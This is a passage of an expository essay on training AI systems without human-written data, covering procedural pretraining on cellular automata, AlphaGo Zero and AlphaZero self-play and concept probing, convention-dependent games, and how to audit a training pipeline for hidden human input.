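Some of that practice shows up in the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers to random values after the automaton stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. They also looked for induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as models with random weights. These heads are useful both for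 following a rule in a grid and for handling a repeated surname in a news story.

Jiang and colleagues first tested their generators on tiny two-layer networks. In one task, the network receives 30 markers, each followed by a value, then one of the markers again, and has to output that marker's value. Networks trained on this task from random weights were right 11% of the time, while those first trained on balanced brackets were right 98% of the time. The benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the tokens within the procedural sequences.

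A badly chosen generator can do harm. Networks that had first learned to reverse lists then learned to sort them with only 17% accuracy, instead of 83%. The damage may be confined to some layers. Pretraining on copying lists barely helped with the marker task when the researchers kept all the weights, but accuracy rose to 99% when they kept only the attention layers and reset the rest.

They then moved to models with 124 million parameters and real data. About 2 million procedural tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the main training data, were enough to clearly improve performance on text, code and mathematics. With procedural data, the models matched the baseline's loss using 55% of the text, 67% of the code and 86% of the mathematics. For text, 2.1 million tokens of sorted or merged lists replaced nearly 300 million tokens of web pages. The mathematics result took more procedural data, 10.4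 million tokens or about 0.65% of the data. After 82 million procedural tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 66% of the text and 75% of the code to match its baseline.

More procedural data did not always help. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the benefit peaked at a moderate number of tokens when the automata had ten or fifteen cell states, but kept growing when they had only two. The best difficulty also depended on what the model trained on next. Web text compresses to 60–70% of its size and code to 32%, and each benefited most from automata whose output compressed about as much.

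### Lower loss without better test scores

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained a small GPT-2-type model first on one of several other kinds of data, then on a modest corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Of the first-stage data, only the cellular automata and random numbers were human-free. The rest were piano music, protein sequences and an artificial grammar with rules taken from annotated English sentences.

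Every kind of data matched or improved on the loss of a model without a first stage. The grammar and the music helped most, followed by automata with 16 states. Automata with 256 states, whose behaviour was noisier, gave an early advantage that had disappeared after 220 million tokens. Even random numbers helped slightly. In the best cases, the model reached the baseline's final loss with about 60% of the tokens.

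Scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge hardly changed. Among the non-language data, the automata with 16 states raised scores most, by 0.4 percentage points without further training and 0.7 points after fine-tuning. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The researchers had expected larger gains on tests of syntax, because brackets, grammars and sentences are all nested, but found no improvement of more than two points. A first stage of training on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much more than any other data did, and raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points.

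### Why the studies reach different conclusions

All three studies found that procedural data can make text easier to predict, with savings of similar size. Their results differ on test scores and on how procedural data compare with more text.

Two studies report similar changes in test scores but reach different conclusions. Jiang and colleagues report lasting gains in grammar on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points for a model with 350 million parameters and by 2.3 points for one with 1.3 billion. Veitsman and colleagues saw changes of up to two points on BLiMP and similar tests, but concluded that there was no reliable gain. They trained five copies of each model to see how much the scores vary by chance, while Jiang and colleagues give no such range for their BLiMP results. Both studies are consistent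 with a small real effect that grows with model size, but chance could also explain some of the changes.

Lee and colleagues also report gains on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of language and logic tasks, the score within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the single-attempt score was slightly lower than the baseline's, 15.0% against 15.4%. A first stage on FineWeb-Edu raised the four-attempt score to 33.5% without improving the model's perplexity, so most of the four-attempt gain does not seem to depend on automata or on better prediction of text.

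The results for text differ mainly because the models had different amounts of it. Lee and colleagues' models were about to train on billions of tokens of web text, so adding more helped little. Veitsman and colleagues used a small corpus that was only one-third English, so Wikipedia gave their model English words, grammar and facts that it would otherwise have had few chances to learn. Veitsman and colleagues also ran each first stage until it stopped improving, while Lee and colleagues gave most of their models a fixed number of tokens.

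Selection probably widened the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried different sequence lengths and numbers of training steps for each generator, then used the best performers in the larger experiments. This makes the results look better than an average generator's would, though it is a sensible way to find a good recipe. Their larger models also had relatively little text for their size, which makes a head start more valuable. The shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' largest model had plenty of text and kept its advantage.

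Two tests count against the idea that early training helps mainly by bringing the weights into a better range, as training on any data might. The small benefit from random numbers raises that possibility. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the learned weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. Lee and colleagues used a formula to set the attention weights to imitate those of trained models. In a model with 400 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 17.81, while training on automata lowered it to 16.32.

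### What the model still learns from text

Procedural data gave the language models in these studies a useful start, but every model then trained on far more human material. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment with web text, data from the automata made up less than 2% of all tokens. Their model had no words until it trained on the web text, and it learned its vocabulary, facts and associations from people, like any other language model.

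Needing less text does not help much if the aim is a system that knows little about people. If a model needs only 55% of a corpus of 655 million tokens, it still trains on about 360 million, which contain more than enough sentences to learn common associations such as the one between nurses and women.

Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on synthetic data, then train them on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. This would let developers control what a model learns about people, although the final model would not be human-free. The researchers have not shown that this approach works. In their closest test, a model trained only on automata had to predict web text whose words had been replaced with automaton tokens. Its predictions improved slightly early in training, but the benefit later faded. Cowsik and colleagues' learner improved more steadily, but it was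 also far from using language.

A better generator would probably not solve this, because a program could generate English only if somebody first put English into it. A network can learn from automata to look for a rule and apply it, but it cannot learn from them that English speakers call a certain animal a dog, since that is an accident of history that no general rule implies.

### Domains that a program can generate

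Systems trained on generated data do better where a program can produce the task itself. In an older example from geometry, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Their program drew random geometric figures, deduced what follows from them using fixed rules, and traced each conclusion back to the assumptions it needs. This gave them about 100 million theorems with proofs. They trained a language model on these from random weights to suggest additional points and lines, a step that a deduction program cannot easily do alone. The combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier method solved ten. People translated the problems into the system's formal language, and the model never needed to learn English.

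Programs can also generate useful tables of data, though this is less obvious because real tables describe the world. Jiang and colleagues mention work from 2021 that trained networks on generated data to imitate Bayesian inference, the method of updating probabilities in the light of evidence. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea with the second version of a model called TabPFN. To make a training table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and records some of the results as columns. TabPFN is given some complete rows and has to predict one column in the others. After training on millions of these tables, it can predict a column in a real table of patients or house prices without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate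 than the standard methods. ForecastPFN, a forecasting model from 2023, used the same approach with artificial time series made of trends, repeating cycles and noise.

TabPFN works without real examples because its task is general. Tables can have many different causes, but the ways their columns depend on one another have much in common, and a program can imitate them. When someone gives the model a table of patients, the information about those patients is in the input and doesn't change the model's weights, so its training is still human-free. However, some later variants of TabPFN were also trained on real tables.

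According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers in 2024 pretrained an image model on variations of a single fractal, a pattern generated by a formula. After fine-tuning, it performed as well as models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fractal replaced the photographs in pretraining, but the model still needed real images to learn what people call the things in them.

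## Self-play from random weights

A board game is another task that a program can produce in full. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a network can create its own training games by playing against itself. These games are not procedural data, because a trained network chooses the moves, but they are still human-free if the network started from random weights and has learned only from such games.

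DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest success of this approach. It plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their motive was practical, not to keep information about people out of the system. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems.

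### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. From the recent positions of the stones, it computes a probability for every possible move and a value v, which estimates the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there.
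2. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The program adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual results.

Within a simulation, the program always follows the move a with the highest value of

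Q(a) + k P(a) √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, and N(a) is the number of times the simulations have tried it. The sum runs over all moves b available in the position, and k is a constant. The second term draws the search towards moves that the network gives a high probability but the simulations have rarely tried. As the number of tries grows, Q(a) matters more.

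In the fourth step, the program lowers the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where π(a) is the share of simulations that chose move a, p(a) is the network's probability for it, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose that the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its simulations on them. The middle term is then 1.14, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 if the network adopts the search's percentages. If the network also gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

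The middle term is the same cross-entropy used to train a student model to match its teacher. In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher is a search that uses only the rules and the network's own earlier estimates. The search can be better than the network because it looks ahead, and near the end of a game it reaches finished positions that the program can score exactly. The network learns to evaluate late positions reliably, which then lets the search do the same for slightly earlier ones, and so on back through the game.

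The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also ran something close to the control experiment that is missing for chatbots. They trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves from a database of human games. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. Human data made the network play more like people, but imitation alone did not make it as strong as self-play did.

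The match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing whether human data holds a system back, because Master used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games. But Master also used board features that people had designed, so the human games may not be the only reason it lost.

### Chess, shogi and the role of the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. A separate network learned each game. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program with an evaluation formula that people had written and tuned. The table gives the results of 100-game matches.

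| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. A single chip would need about five years to do the work those chips did in nine hours.

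Both papers list what the programs did receive from people. The most important item is a perfect simulator, which supplies the legal moves in any position, the result of each move, and the winner at the end. The researchers also arranged the network's inputs to match the grid of the board, and AlphaGo Zero made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the meaning of the position. They borrowed the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings on an earlier self-play run. AlphaZero mostly reused those settings and scaled its random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

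None of this is a record of how people play. People invented the rules and presumably kept them because they make good games, but the rules fit on a few pages and contain nothing about the players. They have the same role as the rule of a cellular automaton. AlphaGo Zero's training games are therefore human-free, even though "without human knowledge" is a slight exaggeration.

### Human concepts without human games

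AlphaGo Zero nevertheless rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Later it found standard human corner sequences, but by the end it more often chose variations that professionals had not known. It learned about ladders (long capturing sequences) only late in training, although people learn about them early. AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each of them frequently during training.

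In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Other researchers had found understandable concepts in image and text networks, but those networks had learned from human data, which might have been the source of the concepts. The team could rule this out because AlphaZero had learned only from self-play.

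They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. "Has both bishops", for example, is 1 or 0, while the safety of the king can be any number on a scale. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish's evaluation formula. They then ran positions from 100,000 human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers. For each concept and block, they fitted a linear probe,

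ĉ = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations and ĉ is the estimate of the concept's value. A penalty on the weights w forced the probe to use few activations, so that it could not do much computing of its own. The researchers scored each numerical concept on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value and c̄ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. For comparison, they fitted probes directly to the board position, and others to random numbers in place of concepts.

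Probes for many concepts were more accurate on the network's activations than on the board, and their accuracy rose during training. At first, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score, but after 64,000 training steps, probes on the activations after ten blocks reached an r² above 0.75. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results. McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. Early in training, this estimate depended mainly on the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later.

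The probes did poorly on several features involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not use these features, or it may spread them over more activations than the penalty allowed. In 12 positions where the probe rated White's chances much more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The probe had apparently detected this threat, which Stockfish accounts for through search, not in the formula.

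A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept, because the probe may have found something that merely correlates with it. The researchers acknowledge this, and no r² threshold establishes that a concept is present. But a false match would have to hold up on new positions, and it would be strange for this to happen with so many concepts. Using positions from human games for the test does not undermine the result either, because the network never learned from them.

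AlphaZero probably learned human-like concepts because it faced the same problem as human players. An exposed king loses games, so any person or program learning to win at chess benefits from tracking king safety. Finding a human-like concept in a model therefore does not prove that human data leaked into its training. Suppose that 95% of strong chess networks trained on human games represent king safety, as do 90% of those trained only by self-play. Finding the concept would then multiply the odds that a network learned from human games by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

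Arbitrary conventions are much better evidence of human text than abilities a system could discover without it. AlphaZero can rediscover the moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, but it could not learn from self-play that the opening is named after a Spanish priest. A model's liking for the number 42 is also hard to explain without human text. Stereotypes fall in between, because some associations follow from facts about the world that a system could learn from other sources.

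AlphaZero is mostly encouraging for the safety case, since it became very capable without any information about people. But McGrath and colleagues could also predict from its activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network anticipates its opponent's moves. Adversarial self-play teaches a system to predict adversaries. AlphaZero's adversary was a copy of itself, not a person, but human-free training does not by itself prevent a system from modelling other agents.

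### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn any AlphaZero concepts they don't already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network for such concepts. Each candidate was a direction in activation space that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from the alternatives it rejected. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible directions.

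The researchers therefore applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another network on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that network then chose better moves in similar positions. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first solved some without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved their scores, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

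This is weak evidence about how well the teaching works. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three rounds, a gain of 6 points is one extra puzzle. Some of the improvement may also come from practice. The result is better evidence that the concepts are not entirely alien, because top players could apparently make some use of them without verbal explanation. So a human-free system may contain both concepts that people already have and concepts they could learn.

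### Games that depend on human conventions

Self-play works so well in chess and Go partly because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value V such that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = V,

where u(x, y) is the first player's average result when the players use strategies x and y, which may include random choices. The first player therefore has a strategy that secures at least V on average against any opponent. A system that finds it through self-play does not need to know how people play, because no human habit can push its average result below V.

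This guarantee does not hold when players need to coordinate. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so either habit works in self-play. A system trained with copies of itself is equally likely to learn either one, regardless of the local custom, so it has a 50% chance of crashing when it meets human drivers. If a game depends on ten such conventions, each with two equally good options, the system will match all of them about one time in 1,000.

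Researchers have found this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and constantly need one another's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they must infer one another's intentions from moves. Many Diplomacy programs learn from people first. For example, in *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained their program on more than 150,000 human games before it played against itself.

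*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, but with seven players its results depended on who the other players were. One DORA agent did no better than average against six agents trained on human data, while one agent trained on human data lost by a wide margin to six copies of DORA. DORA had learned to play well among copies of itself, but its conventions differed from the human ones. The number of players can't fully explain why self-play fell short here, because self-play without human data had already succeeded in six-player poker.

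*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites similar findings for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few short hints. Partners have to agree on what a hint implies, for instance whether "this card is red" means "play it now" or "keep it". Copies of one program can settle on any code that works, but a human partner will misread it. The paper adds that agents free to communicate in any way would almost certainly not arrive at English.

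Its remedy is to bring human data back in. The program first learns to imitate people, then plans its moves while paying a penalty for departing from the imitation:

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected result of strategy π, τ is the imitation of human play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, people's habits have no influence on the plan. With a very large λ, the program simply copies them. The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts.

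A developer may therefore be able to train without human data when success at the task depends only on fixed rules. A task that requires matching people's conventions, as any conversation does, needs some information about those conventions from people, which more self-play can't supply.

### Conjectures and proofs from axioms

Mathematics is a more promising field for general reasoning, because a program can check a proof without knowing how people write one. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built MINIMO, a system that starts from random weights and a set of axioms, and tested it separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The axioms serve the same role as the rules of chess, but nobody tells the system what to prove.

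In MINIMO, one language model both proposes statements and helps to prove them. A random network would normally produce nonsense, so MINIMO restricts it to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Every conjecture is therefore meaningful from the start, although it may be false or trivial. The model then guides the proof search by estimating which steps are promising and how likely they are to succeed, much as AlphaZero's network guides its search for a move.

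Like the proposer in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the system aims for tasks at the edge of its ability. In arithmetic, for example, "0 = 0" is too easy to teach it anything, and a famous open problem would be too hard. Poesia and colleagues report that the system, starting from only the axioms, improved at both tasks in all three fields.

This method is probably the nearest thing to AlphaZero for reasoning, but it covers small areas of mathematics, and its progress there doesn't show that it would work on research problems. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, went much further, but it learned from human mathematics problems that a language model had translated into formal statements.

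A deeper difficulty is deciding which theorems are worth finding. Axioms imply infinitely many true statements, most of them uninteresting. For example, a new system may need some effort to prove that two particular hundred-digit numbers have no common factor, but the result would lead to no further mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes external rewards, such as winning a game or proving a given theorem, from internal ones that a system generates for itself. The simplest internal reward is for reaching any new state. This works for exploring a maze, but not for mathematics, where only some new states are interesting.

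The paper considers basing the reward on a simple and natural class of mathematical problems. That would give the system a direction, but a person would have to choose the class. The training would still be human-free, as it is when a person picks the rule of an automaton, but what the system explores would depend on human taste.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, now wants to apply its approach far beyond games. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a paper on the "era of experience". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they called for a shift from training on human knowledge to systems that learn from the results of their actions. Such a system would keep learning for months or years instead of training once, and would build a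 world model, an internal simulation that predicts what its actions will lead to.

They argue that experience can grow without limit, while people have written only so much text. They also argue that a system that learns from human knowledge is limited by it, while one that learns by trial and error can discover things nobody knows. *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. He expects a superintelligence to discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics.

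AlphaGo Zero is evidence that human examples can be unnecessary and that pure imitation limits a system, but not that starting from human data prevents discovery. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both started from human games, improved through self-play, and beat the best human players. Language models that start from human text can likewise find proofs that nobody has written. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to these models is about how far they can go beyond their starting point, and so far neither side has shown that human text sets a fixed limit.

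Learning from experience does not make training human-free either. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes the prediction as one about agents that learn "primarily" from experience, which leaves room for some human data. More importantly, the experience may itself consist of human material. An agent that browses the web, answers customers or receives ratings from its users learns about people from every interaction, so its training data is not human-free even if all of it comes from the agent's own experience.

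Silver left DeepMind to pursue this programme at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen (*AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*). The site describes the goal as a "superlearner" that develops new knowledge without first working through billions of examples. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that it had recruited six senior people from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the investment firm Flying Fish. Despite the title "cofounders", none of them had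 founded the company, as *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

These reports show that investors take the idea seriously, but they cover money, computers and staff, not experimental results. Folha de Pernambuco described the company as working in secret while it was still negotiating with investors. Judging whether its systems are human-free would require details of their starting weights, environments and rewards, which the size of the investment and Silver's record don't provide.

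### What could replace the rules of a game

AlphaZero's success depended on a simulator that was fast, exact and free. No simulator covers as many subjects as human text does. A program can check a proof or run code, but no program can reliably determine how a new drug will affect a patient or how a change in the law will affect a town. Text is a poor substitute for trying these things, but it contains some information about all of them.

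Building a broader simulator by hand would partly defeat the purpose, because the closer a simulator comes to the breadth of human text, the more information about people it has to contain. A simulation of physics needs equations, which people discovered but are not about people, but a simulation of a town or an economy needs inhabitants who behave like real ones. Any system that learns to succeed in such a simulation will learn to predict them.

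The best reply is that a system could learn a simulator instead of relying on people to write one. It could act in the real world, learn a world model from the results and then practise inside that model. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, did something similar in board games. Its search used a learned model of the game instead of the rules, although a simulator still enforced the rules in its training games. Folha de Pernambuco mentions robotics and electricity grids as possible applications of Silver's approach. These are sensible places to begin because machines can measure the results and the main laws involved are physical.

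Such a system would be difficult to train because of how much experience it would need. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Running that many hour-long laboratory experiments would take about 5,000 years with one apparatus, or six months with 10,000. A good world model would reduce the number of real experiments needed, but the system has to learn the model from experiments too, and plans that depend on the model's mistakes will fail in reality. Some feedback is also unavoidably slow, such as whether a treatment prevents disease 20 years later.

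Another reply is that a system may not need broad experience at first, because it could learn general skills in many artificial worlds and acquire particular facts later. The studies of automata and the self-play system of Cowsik and colleagues slightly support this, but the system would still need a source for those facts. Human-free training is therefore most realistic for systems that work on mathematics, precisely specified software, or physical processes that machines can test quickly, and least realistic for systems that have to deal with people.

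## Auditing a whole pipeline for human input

A developer who trains a system for mathematics or physics without human examples still has to show that no human text entered by another route. The simplest way to check is to follow the pipeline in order, from the starting weights to the last stage of training, and ask at each step which human-written material could have changed the result. It also helps to estimate how much information each route could carry, because the amounts range from a few bits to billions.

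### Starting weights and data generator

If the developer has kept the random seed, an auditor can rerun the initialisation and compare the numbers. The auditor can also repeat the first few hundred training steps to check whether the stated data lead to the stated weights. Every other network in the pipeline needs the same check. The seed may be a number that people favour (Veitsman and colleagues used 11, 17, 42, 2,000 and 3,407), but this does no harm because a random number generator turns the seed into numbers unrelated to its meaning.

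The data generator needs a closer look because it can contain human text in a form that is hard to recognize. Veitsman and colleagues derived their artificial grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with their grammatical structure. They took a part consisting of *Wall Street Journal* articles, removed the words, and counted how often each construction occurs, such as a noun phrase made up of an article and a noun. This gave them 2,664 rules with probabilities. Their program draws sentence structures from these rules and fills each position with one of 512 numbers. Each word class, such as nouns or verbs, has its own set of numbers, whose size depends on how many different words of that class the treebank contains.

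The output would pass any filter for digits, but its "articles" would still come before its "nouns" about as often as they did in the newspaper. The data depend on human-written sentences, so they are not human-free. A developer could avoid the problem by drawing the grammar's rules at random, or by using a language of brackets.

A language model may also have written the generator's code. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) is built on this approach. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, many suggested by problems from two reasoning benchmarks. For each keyword, Claude wrote eight Python programs that generate puzzles, phrase them in English and check the answers. One program fills a grid with random digits and asks for the path between opposite corners with the lowest total. After several rounds of checks, 418 programs remained, and they produced 16,000 training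 puzzles without further use of a language model. Someone who saw only this last step might take the puzzles for procedural data.

Whether the authorship matters depends on how much the model was free to decide. If Claude writes a program for Rule 110, it produces the same output as a program written by hand, and an auditor can confirm this by comparing the two. A program for "a puzzle about seating guests at a wedding" would contain Claude's ideas about guests and weddings. A developer who wants to use a language model to write code should therefore give it an exact specification, and then remove every name, word and unexplained constant from the code.

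### Filters and token vocabulary

A filter that measures how well a sequence compresses adds almost no information about people, while a language model used as a judge adds its preferences. The judge in *ReSyn* accepted or rejected programs and listed the faults of each one that failed. Claude then used these comments to revise the failed programs, so the filter also helped write the data.

Tools for cleaning data can also introduce human input without anyone noticing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English texts from before 1931. The model is not human-free, but its developers also had to keep one kind of text out, and their mistakes are easier to find because facts from after 1930 are recognisable. They had to convert scanned pages into text. Modern systems built on language models tended to insert modern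 facts, while older software was safer but much less accurate. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older software's transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple rules for removing errors raised this to about 70%. A developer of human-free data faces the same choice whenever a trained tool would clean the data better than an explicit program.

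The token vocabulary is a smaller risk. Developers usually build it by merging characters that often occur together in human text. If "1913" has its own token because many books mention that year, while "7286" takes two, a network trained on a program's numbers can learn which numbers people write often from how the numbers are split. Veitsman and colleagues built their vocabulary from English, Dutch and Chinese text, but reserved 512 separate tokens for the first stage of training, so the automaton data used none of the tokens built from human text. A network receives only each token's index, not its spelling, so unused tokens give it almost no information. Giving every symbol or byte its own token removes the problem but makes sequences longer.

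### Rewards, settings and the final stage

Human ratings and a language model's verdicts carry information about people, unlike the rules of Go or a proof checker. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that some technical results from safety methods that use human feedback might still apply if a purely algorithmic source replaced the people. Even a program that checks answers is worth reading, because it may enforce a human habit, for example by accepting 1/2 and rejecting 2/4.

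Developers also choose settings by testing finished models on human material. Lee and colleagues sorted their automata into four ranges of complexity and suggest matching the range to the text or code used in later training. The automata contain no text, but a developer who follows this advice chooses them to suit a particular human corpus. Veitsman and colleagues adjusted one of their automaton generators by hand until it gave a medium range of entropy, and chose the final settings for a competition entry by the model's loss on human language. A stricter developer could choose settings by the loss on sequences from a different generator, or by an estimate of epiplexity. Whichever test they use, developers should list all runs, including failures, because the number of attempts limits how much information about the test data the choice can carry.

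The most human information usually enters in the final stage, which turns a sequence predictor into something people can use. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To make it follow instructions better, they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Last, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback inevitably made the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this process, a smaller version replied in numbered lists like those in modern web articles.

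Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus that ends in 1913. In their question-and-answer data, a reply may use only words and numbers from a given old passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program rejects everything else. The resulting model won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller model with an earlier cutoff whose developer had tuned it on freely written modern replies, so the restriction did not ruin it. But modern influence could still enter, because Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions, a language model judged which pairs were good enough to keep, and the rule does not control how the words in a reply are arranged.

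A model that people can talk to in English must have English in its final training stage. The alternative is an interface that uses a formal notation. A developer who wants both should keep the weights from before the final stage as a separate model, so that an auditor can examine them and nobody applies the results to the chatbot.

### How much each route can carry

Suppose a developer trains N models without any human text and then uses human data D to pick one. Call the models C₁, …, C_N and the number of the chosen one K. Then

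I(D; C_K) ≤ log₂ N.

The models are independent of D, so only the choice K can depend on it, and K has N possible values. Choosing the best of 4,096 settings therefore passes on at most 12 bits of information about D. This limit holds only if the developer fixed all the candidates in advance. If the results of one batch guide the design of the next, each round can add up to the base-2 logarithm of its number of candidates, so ten rounds of 4,096 runs can pass on up to 120 bits.

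Similarly, if a generator's random numbers have nothing to do with people, its output can't contain more human information than its code does, and the code contains at most as many bits as it takes to store it. This limit is the same whether the program produces a thousand tokens or a trillion. A language model is also a program, but its weights count towards its length, so the limit for a model with twelve billion 16-bit weights is about 192 billion bits.

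The table applies these limits to some of the cases above. The length of the generator's code, the 40 bits per grammar rule and the size of the vocabulary in the last row are assumptions.

| Route | Human information at most |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of four ranges of automata, as Lee and colleagues did | 2 bits |
| Choosing the best of 4,096 settings | 12 bits |
| Keeping or rejecting each of about 800 puzzle programs, as He and colleagues did | 800 bits |
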